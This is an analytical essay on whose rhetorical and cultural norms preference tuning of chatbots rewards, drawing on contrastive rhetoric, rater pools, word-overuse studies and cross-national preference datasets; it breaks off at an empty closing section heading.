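# Whose Rhetorical Norms Preference Tuning Encodes as Helpful and Trustworthy

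## Styles of argument and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage of chatbot development in which a rater, either a person or another AI system, compares two or more answers to the same request. Developers then adjust the language model to produce more answers like the one the rater judged better. That answer may be more accurate, but it may also just sound the way the rater expects a good answer to sound. This expectation is a rhetorical norm, a shared sense of what counts as evidence, how personal or direct a speaker may be, and in what order to argue. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes this stage as "largely about style". If so, the norms of the people who supply the judgements help decide how the finished model speaks to everyone who uses it.

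### One question, four answers

Suppose a tenant has had no heating for three weeks and asks whether to report the landlord. An encyclopedia might answer like this:

> Most jurisdictions require landlords to keep rented homes fit to live in, which usually includes working heating. A tenant can complain to the local housing authority, which may inspect the property. Protection against retaliation varies.

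A former tenant might say:

> I reported mine two winters ago. The inspector came within a week and the boiler was running by the end of the month, but the landlord never spoke to me again and I left when the lease ended. I'd still do it. I wish I had photographed the thermometer.

An organiser for a tenants' union:

> Report him today, but knock on your neighbours' doors first. Landlords leave boilers broken because tenants keep quiet. He can lose one complaint in a drawer, but not twelve.

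And an older relative, perhaps:

Halfway across the river, a passenger noticed water coming in at the bottom of the ferry. It's the ferryman's boat, he thought, and the ferryman has a temper. So he lifted his feet onto the bench.

The encyclopedia's answer is in institutional style, the impersonal, balanced, fact-listing prose of reference works and official guidance. It leaves the decision to the tenant. The former tenant offers testimony, a claim that rests on the speaker's own experience. The organiser's answer is advocacy, which openly takes a side and urges action. The ferry story is narrative, which makes its point through a sequence of events, and here the point is implicit.

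Real answers mix these styles. The former tenant also tells a story and ends with a recommendation. The ferry story is narrative without testimony, since nobody claims to have been on the boat. A union leaflet could open with the statute, quote a member and close with a demand. A writer can also advocate in institutional prose, for instance by describing the complaints procedure in detail and leaving out the rent strike.

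The four answers also differ in what they tell the tenant. Only the encyclopedia's answer mentions the law on retaliation, and only the former tenant reports what a complaint can do to relations with a landlord. A rater who picks the encyclopedia's answer may be rewarding its coverage or its style, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

### Contrastive rhetoric and its critics

Teachers of English composition tend to mark down an essay that circles its point as the ferry story does. A well-known source of the idea that other cultures teach people to write that way is Robert Kaplan's *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966). Kaplan wanted to explain why foreign students at American universities who had mastered English grammar still got papers back with the comment "Lacks organization". He argued that the papers were organised, but in a way that native readers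 did not expect.

Kaplan analysed 598 English compositions by foreign students, having started with about 700 and dropped the language groups that were too small. In Kaplan's account, an English paragraph moves straight from a topic statement to its support, or from examples to a conclusion. Arabic speakers built paragraphs from parallel, coordinated clauses. Some "Oriental" writing took an "approach by indirection", circling the subject without addressing it directly. Writers of French, Spanish and Russian digressed in ways an English reader would find irrelevant. Kaplan summarised these patterns in five diagrams that became famous.

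Kaplan's evidence was thin. Every student was writing in a second language, so poor English and a foreign rhetoric were hard to tell apart. Kaplan conceded that the Korean student whose essay illustrates indirection had weaker English than the others. The example of English order was a paragraph by the historian Macaulay, not an essay by an American student. A footnote restricts "Oriental" to Chinese and Korean, although Japanese students had written 135 of the essays, more than any other group. Kaplan discussed only one translated paragraph for Russian. Kaplan did acknowledge that the categories overlap, that Ezra Pound wrote circular paragraphs and William Faulkner digressive ones, and that the English sequence is neither better nor worse than any other.

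The field that grew from the paper became known as contrastive rhetoric. Connor, one of its leading researchers, reviewed the criticisms of it in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (2002). Critics said that it favored the writing of native English speakers and treated cultures as uniform and predictable. Ryuko Kubota, a scholar of language education, objected that it set East against West and promoted Western writing as superior. Connor thought some of the critics were attacking an outdated version of the field, but conceded that it had largely treated cultures as fixed national units, and quoted one of her own definitions as an example.

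Kubota once believed Kaplan's diagrams, but began to doubt them while teaching Japanese to American graduate students in California, as recounted in *Interview with Dr. Ryuko Kubota* (Balyasnikova, 2015). Under Kaplan's model, the students' essays in Japanese should have been linear and coherent, but many were neither. This testimony is a good counterexample, and it suggests that some of what Kaplan attributed to culture was the ordinary difficulty of writing in a language one is still learning.

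Later studies of texts in the writers' own languages mostly do not find Kaplan's patterns. Connor describes an analysis of 20 sales letters from mainland China, all of which developed in a straight line. Connor also describes a comparison of one news story across 14 newspapers in Hong Kong and mainland China, where inductive and deductive structures both appeared in the Chinese and English reports. *Comparing L1 and L2 organizational patterns in the argumentative writing* found that most of the Japanese students it studied organised their essays deductively in both Japanese and English, stating their position before supporting it.

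Some differences between writing cultures do hold up. Connor cites work showing that Finnish researchers put their main point later than native English speakers do, and that Chinese business letters from Hong Kong delay the request and justify it at length. According to the Hong Kong study, the delay came from the relationship between the two firms, not from anything inherent in the Chinese language. Connor later drew attention, in *Mapping multidimensional aspects of research*, to "small" cultures such as academic disciplines, which have their own writing habits.

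When a study compares raters or users by country, a gap between two national averages describes the people sampled, in the language they used and on the kind of text they judged. It does not establish a national way of reasoning, and calling it cultural requires first accounting for schooling, genre, second-language effects and variation within each country. The label "non-Western argumentation" has the same weakness on a larger scale. It groups an Arabic editorial with a Hong Kong business letter because neither is Western, and works only as shorthand for traditions whose norms depart from those of English expository prose. Ignoring cultural differences is also a mistake. Kubota does not deny that they exist, and Connor quotes the linguist Deborah Tannen's warning that ignoring them leads to misreading, and so to "discrimination of another sort".

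Connor reports that readers' expectations determine which writing seems coherent and straightforward. This applies directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's rater, much like Kaplan's composition teacher, marks a text against a norm that its author may not share. The rater's mark has a wider effect than the teacher's, which reaches only one student, because it is used to train a model.

### From base model to chatbot

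Lambert sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. In outline:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. The result continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.
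2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, word by word. This gives it the question-and-answer format, along with whatever manner the examples have.
3. The developers collect comparisons. For each of many prompts, raters see a set of candidate answers, usually written by models, and choose between them.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a single score.
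5. In the optimisation step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started.

Steps three to five are preference tuning in its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). SFT shows the model one answer to copy, while preference tuning works on whole answers and pushes the model towards those raters prefer and away from those they reject. If raters regularly prefer the encyclopedia's answer to the former tenant's, the model learns to avoid writing in the first person, even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

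Developers have since changed parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. This is simpler to run, but it leaves outsiders no separate reward model to test for which styles score well. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, so the chatbot learns the norms the judging model picked up, perhaps from its own preference tuning. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward does not depend on a rater's taste.

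Lambert favours what he calls an elicitation view of these later stages, at least where they are light, in which they amplify behaviour that the base model already contains. Web text includes plenty of testimony, sermons, campaign leaflets and folk tales as well as encyclopedias. On this view, preference tuning would only have to make institutional style the default, because the base model can already produce it.

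### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Critics of chatbot prose often move quickly from how raters choose, to how models write, to who suffers for it. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) do this in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They borrow the idea of procedural rhetoric, meaning persuasion through rules and processes instead of words, and argue that a tuned model's output becomes an authorless "argument" for correct expression. In their account, users mistake a particular norm for a neutral one because they cannot see the raters behind it, and students who rely on the tool may lose the ability to put ideas in their own words. The essay is theoretical and reports no measurements. Its claims about raters' choices, models' writing and harm to users are separate, and some could be true while others are false.

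The descriptive claim that models favour institutional style can mean two things. It can mean that chatbots write in this style more than people do, which researchers can test by comparing chatbot and human answers to the same requests. It can also mean that a reward model, or a chatbot acting as judge, rates the style higher. To test that, researchers have to write the same facts in two styles and compare the scores. The two versions must also match in length, because encyclopedic answers tend to be long and Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF.

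The causal claim is that preference tuning, rather than pretraining or SFT, produces the tilt. Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after each stage. Outsiders cannot do this for the best-known chatbots because the companies do not release the intermediate versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that without a base version of these closed models, the effect of later training cannot be separated from everything else about the model. Even a careful study of ChatGPT's prose can therefore support only the descriptive claim. The usable evidence comes from open families such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whose makers publish a version from every stage, but applying those results to commercial models requires a further assumption.

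Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, make such a comparison using Olmo 3, a later open model family. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at each stage, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, for two versions of the model.

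| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Both versions went through the same kinds of training and ended with nearly the same result, but the losses occurred at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues connect this difference to the training data. Model size may also matter. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that SFT narrowed the output of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 more than DPO did (42.3% against 20.5%), while DPO narrowed the output of the 13-billion-parameter version more (25.6% against 14.9%). There is no reason to expect the same stage to be responsible in all models.

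These studies measure variety, not style. A model that told sixteen nearly identical first-person stories would score as low as one that wrote sixteen nearly identical encyclopedia entries. The studies also show that running the same test on style would be difficult because each training stage inherits the results of the one before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) handles this by training models along five paths, varying whether and where DPO is used, and by using balanced data before the final stage so that the earlier training favors neither side.

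The other difficulty, which is harder to remove, is that the example answers for Olmo 3's SFT came from other companies' finished models, including GPT-4, and GPT models judged some of its preference pairs. If raters at OpenAI taught GPT-4 to sound like a reference work, Olmo could pick up that style by imitation, and a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute it to SFT. Such a comparison can show at which stage a style enters a model, but not whose preferences shaped it. Stronger evidence would come from tuning copies of one SFT model on different raters' choices among the same candidate answers.

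A claim that the tilt is unfair needs evidence that it harms somebody and an argument that no benefit justifies the harm. Measuring the tilt provides neither. The tenant without heating may want the encyclopedia's answer, and a complaint in institutional English may get further with a housing office than one in the tenant's own voice. Kaplan defended teaching foreign students the English paragraph on similar grounds, calling it "a form acceptable in this time and in this place". Connor describes workshops in Finland that taught scientists an Anglo-American style for European Union grant proposals and suggested following Finnish expectations when the application was in Finnish. Those scientists knew that there were two norms and which reader they were writing for, but a chatbot's user may know neither, and a case for unfairness has to show what that user loses.

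## Who rates the answers and what they are told to reward

Chatbot users usually can't find out who the raters were, and they can't ask them anything, whereas the foreign students whose essays Kaplan collected could ask their teacher what "Lacks organization" meant. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, say that developers don't disclose who the raters are, even for open-source models. Most of the public information comes from a few research papers and from job advertisements.

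### Who the raters are

The best-known early rater pools are those behind OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" training data, both from 2022. Lodoen and Orchard report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that the main age group was 25 to 34, and that Anthropic's raters were largely white. The two pools are hard to compare because one is described by nationality and the other by ethnicity. Neither description covers the kind of English the raters learned or what their teachers rewarded, which matter most for style.

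How companies selected raters is more informative. OpenAI screened for people who agreed with one another, and Lodoen and Orchard put their agreement rate at 76%. (Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement.) Anthropic looked for people who wrote well, on the theory that they would be better judges of which answers were helpful, and got a lower agreement rate of 63%. Such filters have a practical purpose, since inconsistent ratings make poor training data, but they also narrow the range of taste. A writing test requires someone to decide what good writing is, and an agreement test excludes people with unusual ideas about what makes a good answer. A rater who liked the ferry story best might fail both. Raters from different countries could have similar tastes if companies selected them with the same kind of test.

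Evidence about more recent rater pools comes mainly from job listings. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of LinkedIn postings for "AI tutors" in South Africa. The journalists Arends and Cleary counted more than 5,770 postings from one recruiter, Mindrift, under only 238 job titles, several of them variations on "Freelance English Editor" and "Freelance English Proofreader". Applicants normally submit a CV and state their level of language proficiency. If working editors and proofreaders answer these advertisements, some raters correct other people's English for a living and may mark down non-standard phrases out of habit. This is a guess, because one can't tell from a job title what the person will rate or for which model. The pools also change quickly. Techsoma, an African technology site, describes abrupt terminations and access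 restrictions for workers in African countries, so even an accurate list of raters' countries might soon be out of date.

Users also rate answers. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that it trains reward models on these choices.

Other raters are language models, which have stylistic preferences from their own training. If the prompt asks them to pick the more helpful answer but doesn't mention tone, those preferences determine how tone affects the choice. An advantage of AI raters is that outsiders can test them. Their instructions are a written prompt, and if the developer publishes it, anyone with access to the judging model can run it again with the styles of the answers changed.

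### What the written guidance covers

Lodoen and Orchard describe three broad criteria that guide human raters: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness includes informativeness, coherence and relevance, and honesty includes expressing an appropriate level of uncertainty. The criteria do not mention genre or register, but they favour some styles. A rater told to reward coherence, for instance, will probably look for the paragraph order they learned at school. The encyclopedia's answer to the tenant is informative, and it shows uncertainty in the conventional way, with "usually" and "may". The organiser expresses no uncertainty, and the ferry story leaves the reader to work out the advice.

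Companies have published more about the behaviour they want from the finished model. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to release documents describing this behaviour, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI has changed the treatment of style in its document, the Model Spec, several times. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed the first version's defaults, which included "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In a later version, OpenAI added a section on formatting and one on conversational manner, where the default was "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

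In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired most of the detailed style guidance. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

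Objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. The tenant could get the organiser's answer by asking for the case for action, but an angry message about the landlord should not be enough. The rule helps prevent flattery, since a model that took up every angry user's cause would be flattering its users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, discusses it alongside the growing criticism of chatbots that do this.

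OpenAI has openly chosen to make advocacy available only on request. Under the honesty value, a model also can't answer as the former tenant did, because it has never had a broken boiler and would be lying. It could still quote a former tenant or give such accounts weight. Most of the stylistic differences between the four answers are left open, including how formal to be, whether to put the main point first and whether to tell a story. The value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which for a question about housing law probably means something close to institutional style.

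When style adapts to "what people prefer", it is unclear whose preferences count. If the model adjusts to each user from the conversation, the tenant might get a plain answer in a familiar voice. If the adjustment happens mainly in training, the preferences are those of the rater pool, and without the written guidance, style is decided by judgements that outsiders can't inspect rather than by a document anyone can read. OpenAI is working on new training methods and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec's text is a poor guide to which of these is happening.

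People also disagree about what counts as style. The retired guidance included instructions to "be curious" and "love humanity". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that these were values and that OpenAI was wrong to treat them as stylistic preferences. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A description of good character may leave even more to taste than a rule does, since people who agree that an adviser should be honest and kind can still disagree about whether that adviser would answer with a statute or a story.

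### The argument about "delve"

If raters' taste fills the gaps in the instructions, it should leave traces in how models write. The most famous possible trace is the word "delve", which, like "intricate" and "underscore", began to appear far more often in scientific abstracts after chatbots became popular. In 2024 Alex Hern, a journalist at the *Guardian*, suggested that "delve" spread because it is more common in Nigerian English and Nigerians were among the people rating the answers.

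Juzek and Ward tested this hypothesis against the International Corpus of English, which has samples of many national varieties. They looked for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and did not find them especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since most of the samples contain about a million words and "delve" is rare.

A follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested raters directly. They had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 half-finished biomedical abstracts and compared the vocabulary. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's output and 51.4 times in the chat version's. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and matched length, one with many of the words the chat version favours and the other with few. Because companies often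 recruit raters in Global South countries where English is widely used, the 400 participants came from such countries, 90% of them from Africa. Juzek and Ward instructed them only to choose the abstract they preferred overall.

After Juzek and Ward removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the abstract with more of these words. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It reversed when that abstract contained "nuanced": only 46.6% of ratings favoured it, perhaps because readers had started to associate the word with chatbots.

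The experiment had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, so it can't show that African raters like these words more than anyone else does. Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Raters may also be skimming unfamiliar material and taking scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality, which American raters might do just as readily. The comparison between the two versions of Llama doesn't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, because the chat version had gone through both. Juzek and Ward think preference tuning is the more likely source of the vocabulary.

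### Llama before and after the Nigerian shutdown

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a Nigerian influence on style more generally by comparing Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, a platform run by Scale AI, which supplies raters to AI developers. If Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, a difference in how the two models changed during training might be due to those raters. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out only a month after the workers lost access and might still have involved Nigerian raters.

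Chooi gave the base and chat versions of each model the same two sets of test questions and counted every pair of neighbouring words in the answers. The comparison texts were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 8.9 million words of American English. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which is 0 if two texts use word pairs with identical frequencies and 1 if they have no word pairs in common. For two sets of frequencies P and Q, with M as their average, the formula is

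JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to Nigerian English from the distance to American English. A larger gap means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
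| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The base models start with the same gap. Further training widened it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The difference between those two changes, 0.0049, is the study's main result. This difference-in-differences design is meant to cancel out whatever affected both models equally.

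Both chat models ended up further from both Nigerian and American English than their base models were. Chooi describes Llama 2 as having moved toward Nigerian English, but this is true only in the sense that it moved less far from the Nigerian texts than from the American ones. The shifts are tiny compared with the distance between the Nigerian and American texts, which is 0.6617.

To see which words were responsible, Chooi ranked the word pairs that distinguished both the Nigerian texts from the American ones and Llama 2's changes from Llama 3.1's. "It is" and "is not" were associated with the Nigerian texts and Llama 2, and "it's a" and "it's not" with the American texts and Llama 3.1. Chooi connects this with research on English in Nigeria, where most people learn English at school, formal English is a sign of education, and "colloquial English" can even mean bad English.

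Chooi considers two objections. The first is that young Nigerians do use contractions. In a 2018 survey at a Nigerian college, 87% of students used them in writing. Chooi replies that the existence of such a survey implies a stigma, but this is a weak reply. The second objection is that all chatbot training may make models more formal. Chooi points out that it didn't for Llama 3.1, which moved toward contractions. This reply is stronger, but it doesn't show that raters caused the difference between the models. Meta could have used more formal example answers when fine-tuning Llama 2, and Chooi acknowledges that such differences in training might explain the result. The models also differ in size (13 billion parameters for Llama 2, 8 billion for Llama 3.1).

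The mismatch between the Nigerian and American texts is a more serious problem. Chooi notes that they may differ in subject and genre as well as national variety, and the rest of the ranking suggests that they do. The American list includes "i was", "and then", "do you" and "trying to", while the Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be", "by the" and "of the". The American pairs could come from any story or conversation in either country, and the Nigerian pairs from any report. The measure may therefore reflect the difference between narrative and institutional style. If so, the result is still interesting, because it would mean that Llama 2's training pushed it toward institutional prose relative to Llama 3.1, but it would not show who caused the shift.

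The role of Nigerian raters is also an inference. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI and cites Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company, but that deal came about two years after Llama 2. Nobody has documented that Nigerians rated Llama 2's answers, or how many did. Even if Meta certainly used the platform, the shutdown could not isolate a Nigerian effect, because Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access on the same day. Chooi proposes checking whether the same drift appears toward Kenyan English but not toward Philippine English, since the shutdown did not affect raters in the Philippines.

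Chooi draws no firm conclusion about "delve". The word is about four times as frequent in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, and its use rose eightfold between Llama 2's base and chat versions, compared with sixfold for Llama 3.1. But these ratios rest on very few cases. The Nigerian texts contain five word pairs with "delve", which could come from only three uses, since a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs. Llama 3.1's chat version, supposedly the one without Nigerian raters, produced 12 of these pairs, compared with 7 for Llama 2's.

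### Formal English as a school subject

Blaming Western raters for the formality of chatbot prose, as critics sometimes do, is too simple. Given Chooi's account of Nigerian schooling, a rater in Lagos might prefer "it is" to "it's" more firmly than one in Los Angeles, though the statistics are inconclusive. Kenyan writers whom readers mistake for chatbots describe a similar norm.

Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, sent a proposal and got a reply asking for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. In the essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang concedes the resemblance and traces it to the composition paper in the exam that then came at the end of Kenyan primary school. The mark could decide which high school pupils went to, so teachers drilled them in balanced sentences, linking phrases and "wow words", such as "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Olang says this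 style descends from the English of colonial administrators and missionaries, and that it became a marker of class after independence. On this account, a Kenyan rater who rewards formal prose is applying a norm that came from Britain and that many British writers have since relaxed.

Students have had similar trouble. Ian Thuku, a 20-year-old at KCA University in Nairobi, told Nation that a lecturer had accused him of using AI for a written assignment and threatened him with a zero. Thuku said he had used ChatGPT to find articles but had not copied from it. Other Kenyan students have been told their work seems "too perfect", and AI-text detectors add to the suspicion.

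These accounts are good evidence that some Kenyans learn to write in a way that readers now associate with chatbots, but weaker evidence about why chatbots write that way. Olang's explanation is that models learned from books, academic papers and legal documents, which would make pretraining the cause rather than the raters. Kenyan writers and chatbots could resemble each other because both learned from formal British prose, even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer.

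The exam style also differs from the encyclopedia's because it could be personal and narrative as well as formal. Olang's teachers set topics such as "A holiday I will never forget", and a good composition opened with a proverb, told a story and ended by returning to its moral. This style falls somewhere between the former tenant's answer and the ferry story. A rater who learned to write like this might mark down the former tenant's "I'd still do it" for the contraction but not object to the two winters of experience behind it.

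## What people in different countries prefer, and which answers they are offered

If schools shape taste as the Kenyan writers describe, people in different countries should choose differently among the same answers. Companies keep their raters' choices private, but some research teams have published large sets of ratings that record where each rater lives.

### PRISM's 1,500 raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The British and American samples roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender. Most of the other participants came through 33 smaller studies, each limited to one country.

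Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Each then held about six conversations, two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Nobody told participants what a good answer looked like, so the scores reflect personal taste more directly than the choices of a company's trained raters do.

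Most people in the survey wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and the average importance ratings for those qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should share their values (the average was 54, with answers spread across the scale). When they wrote their own instructions for a chatbot, professionalism and humanness were common themes. A tenant might like the encyclopedia's answer for its professionalism or the former tenant's for its humanness.

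People's stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may have weakened this relationship. Whatever the cause, asking people whether they like formal or personal answers is a poor substitute for observing which answers they choose.

Model rankings varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These models are long obsolete, so the rankings are only of historical interest. They were unreliable even in 2023, because random samples of 100 people were enough to reshuffle the top ten. People in different regions also asked about different topics, with Americans asking about abortion more than anyone else,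 and some regional groups came mostly from one country. Israelis, for example, made up 94% of the Middle Eastern group.

The finding that individuals disagree is more robust. Participants who happened to ask the same question, such as "Does God exist?", still differed in which answers they liked. No model suited a majority. Even the model Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of coming first against three others, compared with 25% if people had picked at random.

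Kirk and colleagues also tested whether surface features explained the scores. Longer answers, lists and closing questions raised scores. Refusals lowered them, as did disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though to a lesser degree. The result for disclaimers is weak evidence against the idea that people reward everything impersonal. But all these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and none of them measures whether an answer tells a story or argues from experience. PRISM is also poorly suited to studying that, since every answer came from a chatbot told to stay under 50 words. The answers averaged 89 words, which is still short for a story. The participants were also disproportionately white, Western and educated, and 99% of the text is in English.

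### The same answers in five countries

PRISM's participants each asked their own questions, so comparing countries means comparing different conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) fixed the questions and answers in advance. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or "Who were the Normans?", and chose one of four short answers to each. Professional translators translated the material into the local languages, and in India half the participants read Hindi and half read English.

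Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all the answers. One was its default reply. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the sets used one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change.
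- Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values put autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions first.

For example, a traditional answer to someone grieving might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

Each person was scored on both scales by the answers they chose. In all five countries the scores clustered around the middle but spread widely, with a substantial share of people in every combination of values. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer leaned one way or the other compared with the balanced answer. For the answers that people had seen, GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. When the models wrote in English, nearly all of them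 leaned secular-rational and self-expressive.

The models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate this figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model got on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. It is not the share of answers that people would like. Someone far more secular than any of the models still counts as a match, so the figure, if anything, overstates how well the models match people's preferences.

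The main analysis leaves out every case in which a person chose Llama's default reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put the choices back in, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many in every country still scored on the survival side. So people vary more than models do, but the default reply is also popular.

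Of the four answers, the only one that Llama wrote without instructions to take a perspective was much less popular in India than in the United States. The survey can't show why. Indian participants may have disliked the answer's values or found the Hindi translation awkward. They may also have disliked its style, which could have differed from that of the other three because Llama wrote it without those instructions.

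### Raters can't reward what they never see

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four such answers. Averaged across the models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. A religious rater would usually have had to choose among four secular answers. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording a lot without varying the values it expresses.

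Training can't recover the missing preference because a model learns from a comparison only how the winner differs from the losers. If all four answers to the grieving person are secular, the rater's choice may show that they like shorter or warmer answers, but it can't show that they wanted to hear about faith. Hiring more raters, even religious ones, doesn't solve this. Style has the same problem. If a model answers the tenant with four versions of the encyclopedia entry, a rater who loves stories still has to choose one of them.

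Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing the human rater with GPT-4o and giving it a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer. GPT-4o chose between answers to PRISM's opening messages, and they tuned Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then compared the tuned models' answers with those of the original models. A model that has learned nothing should win about 50% of these comparisons. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama after tuning with DPO.

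| What the simulated rater prefers | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, negatively correlated sampling. They asked the model once for four responses that "represent diverse values", instead of running it four times, so that each answer could differ from the others. The request didn't mention religion, security or any other particular value, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%. Using one model this way worked much better than collecting ordinary answers from 21 models, since the 21 had similar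 defaults. The result also fits Lambert's elicitation view, because the models could already write traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted.

This experiment shows that training can teach a model a preference when the candidate answers differ, but not that religious users would be happier with the result. GPT-4o both chose the winning answers and graded the tuned models, so a model could do well by learning GPT-4o's idea of what a traditional person would like. The method also did slightly worse than using PRISM's original answers when the researchers showed the smaller Llama ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it.

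They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the team told raters to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. But the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain many of their choices in English so that auditors could check them. The team removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality checks. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's selection tests, these checks favour certain raters, in this case people who are comfortable justifying themselves in English, and any reward model trained on the data will have the same limit.

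### Different values in the same voice

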